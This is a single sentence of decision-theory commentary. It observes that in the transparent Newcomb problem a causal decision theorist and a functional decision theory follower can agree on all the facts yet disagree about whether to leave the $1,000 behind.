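In the transparent Newcomb problem, a causal theorist and a follower of FDT could agree about what is in the boxes, what the predictor did, what counts as an agent and what counts as a cause, and still disagree about whether to leave the $1,000 behind.
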